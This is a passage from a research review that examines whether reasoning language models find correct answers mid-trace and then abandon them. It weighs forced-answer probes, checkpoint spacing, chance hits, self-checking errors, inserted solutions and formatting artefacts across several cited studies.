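| Ballon and colleagues | One forced answer, before any reasoning | GPQA Diamond; MMLU-Pro | 7–11%; 4–5% | Questions |
| Caldarella and colleagues | A forced answer after every line | GPQA; AIME 2025 | 20–22%; 33% | Questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | A forced answer every 512 tokens, up to 2,048 | MATH-500; OlympiadBench | About 2–4% | Traces |

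**Number of readings.** Extra readings can reveal new losses but can't remove any already found. This probably explains much of the difference between the two GPQA results. Qwen3's scores in Caldarella and colleagues' study, 37.0% without a trace and 55.8% with one, are within the ranges that Ballon and colleagues report for their five models. But Ballon and colleagues took one early reading, while Caldarella and colleagues took one after each line of traces that averaged about 125 lines. A single early reading would miss almost all of the brief flips that Datta and colleagues observed, while readings after every line would often detect them.

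Zhou and colleagues used 240 traces to test the effect of spacing directly. They found five losses with a reading every 1,024 tokens, five with one every 512 and seven with one every 256. The 40% increase amounts to two traces. Even their closest spacing is much wider than one reading per line. They also ignored any right answer that first appeared after 2,048 tokens, which lowers their count.

The limit on trace length also matters. In one comparison, 44% of traces had not finished at 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens reduced that share to 11%, and the loss rate rose from 2.5% to 3.3%. Cutting traces short does not seem to be the main reason for the low loss rate, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a larger effect.

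Once a model has stated an answer, forcing it to finish at that point almost always gives the same answer. To build training data, Kang and colleagues cut traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at a stated answer and had the model finish from there. Fewer than 0.5% of the cut traces led to a different answer. The answers in these traces were unusually stable, because Kang and colleagues had kept only traces that stated the right answer more than six times and ended with it.

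Most forced readings come from places where the model has not stated an answer. Zhou and colleagues cut traces at 160 points and let the model respond without the words that force an answer. It gave no answer in 69% of cases. When it did give one, that answer and the forced one were either both correct or both wrong 85.7% of the time. A count of forced answers therefore includes many that the model never wrote, like the 41 in the invented trace that ended in 47.

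A model can lose a correct answer only on a question it ultimately gets wrong, so harder benchmarks leave room for more losses. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 98.4% on MATH-500, so it can have lost correct answers in at most 1.6% of its traces, however often one checks them. Qwen3 scored 58.3% on AIME 2025 and could have lost up to 41.7%. Ballon and colleagues found more losses on GPQA Diamond than on MMLU-Pro and suggest that longer reasoning sometimes leads models to wrong answers on harder questions. GPQA Diamond also has four options per question instead of MMLU-Pro's ten, so a guess made before any reasoning is more often right and models have more lucky answers to lose.

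Difficulty mattered less in the work of Zhou and colleagues. Their smaller model lost 3.8% of answers on OlympiadBench, where its final accuracy was only 48.8%, and 3.4% on MATH-500. Neither benchmark is multiple-choice. On hard problems without answer options, the model may have fewer correct answers to abandon because it reaches them less often.

The same losses can look small or large depending on the denominator. Qwen3 reached and then abandoned the correct answer on 22.1% of all GPQA questions, which is 28% of the questions on which it was ever right and exactly half of those on which it ended wrong. On AIME 2025, the three shares are 33%, 36% and 80%.

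The losses that Ballon and colleagues found are best measured as a share of the questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning. Their published ranges imply that the model lost 17% to 36% of these correct answers on GPQA Diamond when it reasoned, and 8% to 12% on MMLU-Pro.

Zhou and colleagues measured a similar quantity with a different method and got a much lower figure. They took every trace in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's forced answer was correct at some checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended. They cut each trace at the first such checkpoint, which gave 379 prefixes, and sampled four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2), and for 348 of the 379 prefixes, all four continuations ended with the correct answer.

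The models in these two studies reached their early answers in very different ways. On GPQA Diamond, the model chose among four options before doing any work, and its accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On MATH-500, it had usually written hundreds of tokens of working and had to produce its own answer. It abandoned correct early answers far less often on MATH-500. A loss rate that combines both kinds of answer therefore depends heavily on how many questions a model can get right before doing any work.

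### When scores fall with more reasoning

Some models score lower when they reason for longer, and people often take this as a sign that the models abandon correct answers. This evidence matters because it also covers closed models.

Users can set how much effort a Claude model puts into a task, and Anthropic's 2026 system cards, its reports on the testing of each new model, include several cases where a model scored lower at a higher setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower pass rate at maximum effort than at the setting just below it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 both showed the same decline on FrontierCode, another programming benchmark. On DeepSearchQA, which tests research by web search, Claude Mythos 5 did worse at high effort than at medium, and Claude Mythos Preview did worse at maximum than at high.

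Comparisons like these use a new run for each effort setting, so a task that the model passes at one setting and fails at the next may have gone differently by chance. If a model passes a task in half of its attempts, it will pass the first and fail the second in a quarter of all pairs of attempts, even if the effort setting has no effect. A fall in the overall score shows that more tasks changed from pass to fail than from fail to pass, which could be due to chance if the fall is small. It does not show that the longer run ever contained a working solution. The model might have chosen a more ambitious approach from the start, or the longer run might have reached a limit on time or text.

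The "Wait" experiment by Ghosal and colleagues comes closer because the models had to continue reasoning. Accuracy ended 17 points below its peak, and it rose and fell similarly when the researchers set a minimum number of thinking tokens instead. If the longer traces are continuations of the shorter ones, the first identity implies that the model lost correct answers on at least 17% of the questions. These would be real losses, but the repeated "Wait" may have caused them by suggesting that the answer was wrong.

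Other work compares traces of different lengths without making the model continue. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. Such curves are hard to interpret because hard questions lead to long traces. Ballon and colleagues, who did not control for question difficulty, found that the longest traces were the least accurate for every model on both benchmarks. They think the models reasoned for longer because they were struggling.

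Zhou and colleagues show how the same problem affects curves that plot accuracy at each token count among the traces still running. Suppose four traces are running and three of them would give the right answer if interrupted. Two of those three now finish. Accuracy among the remaining traces drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. To separate the two effects, they split each change in the curve into

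- the change in accuracy among the traces that are still running at the later point, and
- the change that comes from other traces finishing and leaving the group.

Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Answers in the traces that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of finished traces lowered accuracy by 16.8. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, because answers in continuing traces improved by 20.0 while the departure of finished traces lowered accuracy by 24.4. They repeated the analysis on 11 combinations of six models, two benchmarks and several settings. Accuracy among unfinished traces fell in ten of these, and in every one the answers in continuing traces improved on average. The evidence is weaker for the longest traces. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the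 estimated improvement was 7.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8.

A simpler comparison, which needs no forced answers, supports the same conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the smaller model's traces by length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among traces the model had ended on its own. Traces that hit the token limit, 41% of the total, accounted for most of the apparent decline.

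Even so, the smaller model lost a right answer in 3.4% of its traces on the same benchmark where its answers were improving overall.

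## What happens in the trace when a correct answer is overturned

A count of lost answers compares two points in a trace but does not show what the model wrote between them. Caldarella and colleagues studied 4,842 traces in which models that reason about images had lost a correct answer. They read each trace from the last prefix at which the model still gave the right answer through to the wrong final answer. If a model lost the right answer, recovered it and lost it again, this method covers only the last loss.

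### Visual, calculation and logical errors

Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as judge. It received the text up to the last correct prefix, the full trace, the correct answer and, where available, the image. Its instructions were to consider only what the model had added after that prefix and to choose one main cause:

- **Visual error:** the model misreads or invents something in the image, such as a label, a count or a spatial relation.
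- **Calculation error:** the model reads the image correctly and takes a sound approach, but makes a mistake in arithmetic, algebra, units or the choice of formula.
- **Logical error:** the model goes wrong in some other way, for instance by contradicting itself or changing its answer without new evidence.

In one trace, the model correctly answers six to a question about bricks in a picture. It then writes that two bricks are missing on the right side, which is false, and changes its answer to five. This is a visual error, because the arithmetic that follows is consistent but starts from something that is not in the picture. In an example of a logical error, the model correctly answers that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changes its answer to herring, although its own explanation has herring increasing.

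The table gives the average share of each error across the five models, counting each model equally.

| Benchmark | Visual | Calculation | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMCBench | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| MathVision | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| MathVista | 43% | 13% | 44% |
| MMStar | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| MathVerse | 28% | 15% | 58% |
| AI2D | 53% | 1% | 46% |

Calculation errors were the smallest category for every model on every benchmark and never exceeded 21%. Visual errors were the largest category in 15 of the 30 model-benchmark pairs and logical errors in 14, with one tie.

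Calculation errors are never the most common type, partly because of how the types are defined. A mistake counts as a calculation error only if the model has read the image correctly and chosen a sound approach, while the logical category includes every unexplained change of answer. Many of the questions also need little arithmetic, especially those in AI2D, which is about diagrams. Calculation errors may also be less likely once a model has found the right answer. A model that repeats a correct calculation will usually get the same result, so a different result requires a different input or a reason to reject the first one.

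These shares depend on a single judge model. Caldarella and colleagues tested their estimate of the first correct prefix with different random seeds, forcing phrases and answer extractors, but those checks did not cover the error labels. The judge model had to pick a category even when the cause was ambiguous. It could also name secondary causes, but the published shares count only the main one, so a trace in which the reasoning model misreads a diagram and then contradicts itself is counted in one category.

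The labels also don't show whether the model had reasoned its way to the correct answer or guessed it. On many questions, the models first gave the right answer with no reasoning. If the empty prefix was the only one that led to the right answer, the judge model was labeling mistakes in the whole derivation, and the abandoned answer may have been a guess.

### Checks that reject a right answer

*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, shows more directly how checking spoils answers. In separate self-correction runs, models reviewed their answers and then revised them. In 69.6% of cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model had found a fault that did not exist. When a review succeeded, the faults it found were mostly in formulas (28.6%), calculations (25.1%) or concepts (24.2%). In Caldarella and colleagues' traces, by contrast, arithmetic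 seldom explains the lost answers. Self-correction turned right answers wrong on 2.6% of easy questions and 1.1% of hard ones, which fits the cost-of-checking account, since models have more right answers to spoil on easy questions. But a model told to review its work may look harder for faults than one that checks unprompted.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined unprompted checks in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model from the makers of Qwen. After reaching an initial answer to a mathematics problem, both models often go on to check it. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. Most of the checking repeated earlier reasoning.

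This is good evidence that the checks mostly had no effect, but weak evidence that they were harmful. If a check were equally likely to repair or spoil an answer, three changes would all be losses one time in eight. The result also seems to conflict with that of Kang and colleagues, whose models became more accurate after the first stated answer, but the two studies may cover different stretches of text. Kang and colleagues start from the first answer, even a tentative one, so their gains could come from corrections that the model makes before it begins a formal check.

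Chen and colleagues then tested whether better checks would help. They had sorted 277,534 steps from mathematics traces into 17 types, mostly with an automated annotator. When the models reflected, they mainly reviewed their steps for errors and rarely examined why an attempt had failed or changed their strategy as a result. The researchers took 62 wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct and cut each trace just after the first wrong answer. They gave the model instructions, with examples, to identify the cause of the failure, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its strategy. It reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases.

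The model might have got some of those 43 right by trying again from the same point without the prompt, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison. They also tested the prompt only on wrong answers, so the result does not show how often it would make a model abandon a right one. That rate determines whether the prompt is useful in practice, when nobody knows which answers are wrong. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87% of the AIME problems in their data. If the prompt corrected 69% of the remaining 13%, accuracy would rise by 9 points, but losing about 10% of the right answers would cancel that gain.

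In the newer MiniMax-M2, unlike in the earlier models, self-checking made up a larger share of correct traces than of incorrect ones. The ineffective self-checking seen in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ may therefore not be typical of later models.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classifies failed traces from a counting task. In 140 of them, the model repeated nearly identical counts until it reached its token limit, sometimes finding the correct number and then abandoning it. In another 55, the model computed a number that did not appear in its visible answer. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a related case that it calls rare. The model misread a problem, corrected itself after writing "Wait" many times and ended its trace on the right conclusion. It then wrote a wrong answer, so no step in the trace shows the correct answer being overturned.

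### Correct solutions inserted into a trace

Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested what models do with a correct solution that they did not write. They used the AIME 2024 problems and three models: a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained by reinforcement learning. The procedure had four steps:

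1. Let the model write a trace and divide it into "thoughts" wherever "Wait" or "Alternatively" appears.
2. Cut the trace after one of these thoughts, or before the first.
3. Append the full correct solution, including its reasoning and answer, after a phrase such as "Alternatively," so that it resembles the model's next idea.
4. Let the model continue without further instructions, and repeat the test at every other cut.

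All three models often wrote at length after the inserted correct solution, doubting and sometimes discarding it. On one problem, DeepScaleR-1.5B almost always ended with a wrong answer. The researchers saw only two clear cases of the opposite pattern. In one, DeepScaleR-1.5B consistently accepted the solution once it was placed after the 17th thought, and its continuations became short and stable. The Llama model accepted the solution within 2,000 tokens on four problems but usually wrote far more on the others, even when it ended with the right answer.

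No model confidently reached the correct answer, 315, on the last problem of the second AIME exam, even when the solution had been inserted into its trace. In one continuation, the model generated nearly 3,000 tokens after the insertion before it wrote that 315 "might be correct" given the time it had.

Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues mainly report how many tokens the models wrote after the insertion. They do not give the overall share of continuations that ended wrong, so the experiment shows that models can reject a correct solution but not how often they do. Rejecting an inserted solution also differs from abandoning one the model reached itself. The model may be unable to verify the inserted solution, especially if the problem is beyond its ability, in which case it is not ignoring something it knows. The word "Alternatively" may also have led the model to treat the solution as one option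 among several.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a model guided with hints. When the model resumed after a hint, it would either close its trace at once or write a word such as "Wait" or "But", discard the hint and return to its own line of reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote the hints in the model's style and opened each one with a statement that the reasoning was not finished. They also blocked the closing marker and a list of words like "Wait" and "But" for the next 200 tokens. The need for these measures suggests that a model's earlier reasoning strongly influences what it writes next.

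That pull complicates the insertion experiment, because most of the inserted solutions followed reasoning that might already have gone wrong. In the design of Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues, only the insertion before the first thought is free of earlier errors. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem when testing whether a model can build on correct work, because it inserts a stronger model's partial solution before the weaker model has written anything.

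### Changes of approach in mid-trace

Models sometimes abandon their whole method for another. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether such shifts are moments of insight. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and collected over a million traces at different stages of training. GPT-4o labeled about 6.3% of the traces as ones in which the model switched strategies.

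Shifts mostly went with lower accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.6% of the traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without. This gap is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The mathematics results are more informative. Accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, and adjusting for the problem and the sampling temperature narrowed the 18-point gap to about 8. On crosswords, the adjusted difference could easily have been due to chance.

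The evidence on larger reasoning models is less clear. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro give two conflicting shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, at most 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table. In the table, the model's accuracy without a shift is only 54%. A later version solved nearly all of the same problems in Kang and colleagues' study, so the test conditions in the first study may have lowered the model's accuracy.

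These results don't show that changing approach causes models to abandon correct answers. Models may switch because they are stuck, and most of the traces with a shift may never have contained a correct answer. Two other studies have the same limitation. *Know When to Stop* (2026) finds more recomputation and self-contradiction in wrong traces than in correct ones of similar length. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) finds more backtracking in wrong traces, especially towards the end. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones, and over 90% of traces in each group contained at least one backtrack. Early revision is therefore normal in correct traces, but a trace still being revised near its end is more likely to be wrong.

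In a second experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did count right answers that turned wrong. After each completed response, they queried the model again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Across 320,000 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second response corrected a wrong answer in 50,574 pairs and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 23,500.

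The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and abandoned about 23% of its right ones. Accuracy rose only because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If these rates stayed the same, the cue would lower the accuracy of any model that was already right more than about half the time.

Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and the crossword results are close to that, with 5,380 gains and 5,004 losses. In mathematics, gains were more than twice as common as losses, so the models were doing more than drawing another answer at random when they reconsidered.

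### Underthinking

Early work on reasoning models described a different problem: models tend to leave promising lines of reasoning before they have explored them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and versions of DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics and science questions, and reported that over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one "correct thought".

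Wang and colleagues counted some thoughts as correct even though they didn't contain the correct answer. They had one model divide each response into thoughts, then gave each thought and the right answer to two other models, which rated how confident they were that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave the top score. In their main example, the model begins well by recognising that two equations describe ellipses, but it leaves the idea after 411 tokens, never carries out the solution, and writes about 7,270 more tokens before guessing.

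The 70% figure may also be too high. When Wang and colleagues tested their method on 55 incorrect thoughts, it judged about 18% of them correct. If its errors were independent, a response with six thoughts, all incorrect, would appear to contain a correct one 70% of the time, and their example response contained 25 thoughts.

Wang and colleagues tried to make models switch between thoughts less often. During the first 600 tokens of each thought, they lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively", which made the model less likely to choose them. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 73.8% to 74.8%.

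A model could keep a correct answer by stopping when it reaches one, but stopping at a promising thought can also lead to an error. In the invented example about multiples of 3 and 5, stopping at the first checkpoint would have given the wrong answer, 53, even though the counting up to that point was sound.

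## Whether the lost answers are chance hits

A model that guesses at random will often give the right answer at least once if its answer is checked enough times. Suppose a researcher forces an answer at nine points in a trace, from 10% to 90% of its length, and the model makes an independent random guess each time. The chance that at least one guess is right is 92.5% with four options, 61.3% with ten, and about 0.9% with the whole numbers from 0 to 999, the range of answers on the AIME.

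If models guessed like this, a lost answer would be strong evidence of knowledge on an AIME problem and almost no evidence on a four-option question. But real models tend to keep the same answer from one reading to the next, and they choose among a few plausible candidates instead of everything the question permits.

### Persistence and plausible candidates

A model that guessed at random among four options at each reading would change its answer 75% of the time. In the GPQA Diamond traces of Ballon and colleagues, the leading option changed between the 90% point and the end of the trace in only 12% to 30% of cases, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it changed in 7% to 20% of cases.

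To see what persistence does, suppose that a guess changes with probability f between one reading and the next, and moves to each of the other answers with equal probability. With n possible answers and k readings before the final one, the chance of a lost answer is

(1 − 1/n) × [1 − (1 − f/(n − 1))^k].

The first factor is the chance that the final answer is wrong, and the second is the chance that at least one earlier reading was right. The table uses nine earlier readings and sets f at 15%, which lies within the range for both benchmarks.

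| Answers the model guesses among | Right at least once, independent guesses | Lost, independent guesses | Right at least once, 15% change | Lost, 15% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 65% | 64% | 34% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 69% | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 61.3% | 55% | 21% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Persistence cuts the expected losses by about half when the model guesses among three answers and by more when it guesses among four or more. Even so, a model that only guesses would lose the right answer on more than a quarter of four-option questions.

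Chance hits are more likely when only a few answers are plausible. In the invented problem about multiples of 3 and 5, the answer could be any whole number up to 100, but the working suggests only 53, 47 and 41. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) finds the same tendency in failed forced answers. In 30% of them, the model gave a recognisable intermediate result, such as a partial sum, and in 11% it gave an answer that had the wrong sign or parity or was off by one. A model that switches among three candidates belongs in the first row of the table, however many answers the question allows. If the right answer is among the three only half the time, the expected loss rate falls from 34% to 17%, which is still far above 0.1%.

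When a model wavers like this, giving the right answer is only partly luck. If it has narrowed a thousand numbers to three, one of them right, it has already made useful progress, and only which of the three it gives when interrupted is due to chance.

An experiment by Ballon and colleagues suggests roughly how many options a model is choosing among. They took partial traces from which one model had answered wrongly, gave them to a second model and forced an immediate answer. Their averages for 11 pairs of models imply that when the second model did not repeat the first model's mistake, it was right 42% to 53% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 30% to 50% on MMLU-Pro. Guessing at random among the remaining options would give 33% and 11%. The forced answers were therefore only moderately better than chance on GPQA Diamond. They were much better than chance on MMLU-Pro, but a model that ruled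 out all but two or three of the remaining options and then guessed would do about as well. MMLU-Pro's ten options may therefore be little better than GPQA Diamond's four at preventing lucky hits.

### Questions that lose their answer again

The 2026 LessWrong study looked for "fragile correctness", its term for a state in which a model favours the right answer but further reasoning can change its answer. It applied the method of Ballon and colleagues to Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. The model lost the right answer on 179 of the 1,198 questions, or 14.9%. The rate was 28.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.2% on MMLU-Pro.

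The persistent guesser in the table would produce almost exactly these rates, but the match is misleading because that guesser would also finish with an accuracy of 25% or 10%. A model can lose answers only on the questions it finally gets wrong, and a better model has fewer of those. Among the guesser's wrong traces with four options, 37% contain an earlier correct answer. If Gemma ended wrong on 40% of GPQA Diamond questions, guessing would account for losses on about 15% of questions, roughly half the observed rate. Doubling the guesser's rate of change to 30% would raise those losses to about 25% of questions. How much of the loss chance can explain therefore depends heavily on how often the model changes its answer, which a loss rate does not measure.

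When the study reran the questions that had shown a loss, Gemma lost the right answer again on 46.8% of them, far more often than on questions it had originally finished correctly or answered wrongly throughout. If every question had the same 14.9% risk of a loss, only about 14.9% would have shown a second one, so some questions are much more prone to losses than others. Guessing can also explain this difference, because both percentages would result if Gemma guessed on about 32% of the questions, lost the answer in 46.8% of its attempts at those, and never lost it on the rest.

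The low rate on questions that the model got wrong throughout is more informative, because it shows that difficulty alone does not produce losses. But a model can be wrong throughout because it is confident in a wrong answer, in which case it is unlikely to change its answer.

In about 25% of the original cases, Gemma lost the right answer again in the rerun after giving it a probability above 0.9. In these cases, it is unlikely that the right option was only narrowly ahead by chance when the answer was read. Gemma may still have been guessing, because a forced answer can repeat a guess already written in the trace. High confidence was also a poor guide to correctness in the models that Ballon and colleagues tested. Confidence rose along the trace for both right and wrong answers, and before the end of GPQA Diamond traces it was only about 5 to 15 percentage points higher for right ones.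 Interpreting the 25% would require knowing how often Gemma gave a wrong option a probability above 0.9 and then abandoned it.

The 46.8% comes from rerunning the whole question. A reader thought this might show more about the question's difficulty than about the model's state at the checkpoint, and suggested resampling from the correct checkpoint instead. If most of the resampled endings were wrong, the reader argued, that would show the state was fragile. The author replied that a lucky guess on a hard question would also lead to mostly wrong endings.

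The objection is right about resampling on its own, but comparing continuations from the prefix with fresh runs from the bare question would answer much of it. The continuations should succeed about as often as the fresh runs if the correct answer was only luck, and more often if the prefix contains sound working.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measures both rates, though for a different purpose. It takes failed traces by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026, cuts each at ten evenly spaced points and samples 16 continuations from every cut, along with attempts from the question alone. In the traces it presents, continuations from the early cuts often succeed, but the success rate then drops sharply and stays low. The model could therefore often solve these problems, and something specific seems to have gone wrong partway through, perhaps a bad step or a random choice among several candidates. The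 paper did not select cuts where a forced answer was right, so it does not test lost answers directly.

Zhou and colleagues continued traces from 379 points where the model answered correctly when forced to answer. Only 12 of those points came from traces that had originally ended wrong. New continuations from the 12 ended with the right answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for all other points. Losing the answer about half the time is consistent with a lucky hit, but also with a properly derived answer that an unreliable check overturns half the time.

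The other 367 points are evidence that early right answers are not generally due to chance, because a lucky guess would be unlikely to survive in 98% of continuations. But many of these problems were probably easy enough for the model to solve from any starting point, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about whether the answers it lost were chance hits.

The losses were as concentrated as Gemma's, this time on mathematics problems without answer options. The model attempted each of 367 problems eight times, and the ten most affected problems produced 40% of the lost answers. It lost a right answer in about half of its runs on those ten and in about 2% of its runs on the rest. On five problems, it lost a right answer in at least five of the eight runs. If the risk were equal for every problem, the expected number of such problems would be zero.

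At 90 of the 379 points, Zhou and colleagues also inserted a sentence to the effect that the model had made an error and the answer was some wrong number. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right 32.2% of the time and repeated the wrong number 64.4% of the time. When free to continue, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. A model that had only guessed would have had little basis for rejecting the false correction, so it could evidently work out the answer at most of these points. But because forced answers so often repeated the suggested number, some could also have been right only because the model had mentioned the right number in passing.

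Random variation in the forced answer itself seems to matter less. The average accuracy of forced answers differed by only 0.7 points between choosing the most probable token at each step and sampling at random. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found falls in accuracy that were too large for their model of sampling noise to explain. Most of the remaining chance variation would have to come from the text of the trace. Yet the loss rate stayed between 1% and 4% when Zhou and colleagues made the text more random by raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.9.

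### Answer-distribution trajectories

Rollouts avoid the problem that a forced answer may merely echo the last sentence. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used them to sort wrong traces by when the right answer led, meaning it was the most common result among 16 rollouts or tied for most common. In an escape, the right answer leads at the start but not at the end. In a failed rescue, it leads only partway through. In a "stochastic miss", it leads at the end, but the model's actual answer is still wrong. In the remaining traces, it never leads.

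In a stochastic miss, the model was more likely to give the right answer than any other but by chance produced a wrong one. Escapes and failed rescues are the cases in which reasoning moved the model away from the right answer. The researchers plotted how common each pattern was in 16 models and found that models with similar accuracy could have markedly different mixtures. Two models with the same score may therefore differ greatly in how often they had the right answer within reach.

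Failed rescues are particularly easy to produce by chance, because 16 rollouts give only a rough estimate of how likely each answer is. Suppose that the right answer has a constant 30% chance throughout a trace and a single wrong answer has the other 70%. In any set of 16 rollouts, the right answer has about a 7% chance of leading or tying. A trace of 240 tokens has 16 checkpoints, each with its own rollouts, so the right answer has about a 71% chance of leading or tying at least once. The trace may then look as if it found the right answer and lost it, even though the answer's probability never changed. Escapes are less prone to this error because they depend only on the first and last checkpoints.

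One of their tests suggests that changes in the leading answer are not all random. They compared temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 in four models on grade-school arithmetic problems. The higher temperature spread the rollouts over more answers and delayed when one answer became dominant, but had less effect on how often the leading answer changed.

These results may not carry over to long reasoning traces. Only one of the 16 models, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model of the kind discussed here. Traces were limited to 600 tokens and averaged 240 in the most accurate quarter of model-task pairs. Zhou and colleagues, by comparison, took their first reading at token 512. Most of the tasks were also easy, such as school word problems and multiple-choice science questions, so the models had less need for the repeated checking seen on contest mathematics.

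### Free-form and multiple-choice questions

The main published argument that the lost answers are not chance hits is that Caldarella and colleagues found a higher loss rate on free-form questions (24% of those solved) than on multiple-choice questions (11%). As the table of guessing rates shows, this is evidence against chance only if free-form guesses range over many answers. The comparison also has a problem with its denominator.

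A question counts as solved if the model was right at the end or at any earlier prefix. The share of solved questions that a model loses therefore rises when its final accuracy falls, even if wrong traces are no more likely to contain a correct answer. If half of all wrong traces contain one in both formats, a model that finishes right on 80% of multiple-choice questions and 61% of free-form ones will lose 11% and 24% of its solved questions, which are the published figures. A difference in difficulty between the formats could produce the whole gap.

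Their results show how much the denominator matters. R1-VL, one of the image models, lost 9% of its solved questions on the diagram set AI2D and 23% on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems where it was much less accurate. As a share of the questions it finally got wrong, the losses were larger on AI2D (40%) than on MathVerse (33%), even though MathVerse traces were about four times as long and gave the model more opportunities for a hit.

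Caldarella and colleagues report the same pattern in language-only models, but all the multiple-choice questions in that comparison come from GPQA and all the free-form ones from AIME 2025, so the effect of format cannot be separated from the effects of difficulty or of how many times the model was made to answer. Qwen3 was made to answer after each line of its trace, and its traces averaged about 126 lines on GPQA and 373 on AIME 2025. Among the questions it finally got wrong, Qwen3 had been right at some point on 50% in GPQA and 80% in AIME 2025. For InternS1, the two figures were nearly the same, at 57% and 55%.

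With that many readings, the large range of AIME answers only partly guards against chance hits. About 374 independent guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right number 31% of the time, and 515, the number of readings for InternS1, would include it 40% of the time. Blind guessing would do much worse in practice, because readings taken one line apart are far from independent. Qwen3's 80% is well above even these generous estimates, but InternS1's 55% may rest on only 11 wrong answers and does not clearly exceed 40%.

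The timing of Qwen3's hits is better evidence. Blind guesses would be as likely to succeed late in a trace as early, so the first hit would come about halfway through on average. Qwen3's first correct prefix on AIME 2025 came after an average of 29.9 lines. That average includes questions it went on to answer correctly. Even if it had all of those right from the start, the lost answers first appeared no later than about line 90 on average. The model was therefore not picking numbers blindly from the full range, though it may have been choosing among a few candidates it had found early.

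Even if a model knows equally much in both cases, we would also expect it to lose more correct answers on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, because free-form questions give no options to check a result against. On a multiple-choice question, a model that makes a slip will often get a result that matches none of the options and have to look again.

### Formatting and memorised answers

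Some apparent losses come from how the answer is read, not from lucky guesses or abandoned knowledge. The clearest case is the LaTeX box in 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces, which pushed the final reading towards option A. Ballon and colleagues read the answer from the first token after the trace, taking the most probable option letter. In the boxed traces, most of the probability seems to go to formatting, and the most probable letter is usually A.

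On MMLU-Pro, the reading was A in 68% of the traces with a box and 11% of those without. Accuracy was 34% with a box and 72% without. If the boxed traces would otherwise have been as accurate as the rest, the formatting lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. A study that compared the final reading with one taken just before the end could count most of those points as lost answers. That would be more than the 4–5% that the models lost between having no trace and having a full one. On GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives a drop of only about 2 points. The problem was largely confined to this model. The other two Qwen3 models used a box in 1% to 3% of traces, and the gpt-oss models never did.

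A bias towards one answer letter can also create false hits. If a model tends to answer A when it is unsure, its early readings will usually be right on questions where A is correct, and any later change will look like a lost correct answer. Repeating the measurement with the options in a different order would expose these cases.

Memorised answers would also produce losses, because a model can remember an answer that it cannot derive. A model that saw a contest problem and its answer during training might give that answer when forced to respond at once, then make a mistake while working through the problem and reach a different one. In the tests by Caldarella and colleagues, Qwen3 solved 25.0% of the AIME 2025 problems with no reasoning trace, and InternS1 solved 11.1%. Random guessing would solve 0.1%. These figures do not prove memorisation, since some AIME problems may be simple enough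 to solve without writing anything. They may also represent as few as three problems for Qwen3 and two for InternS1.

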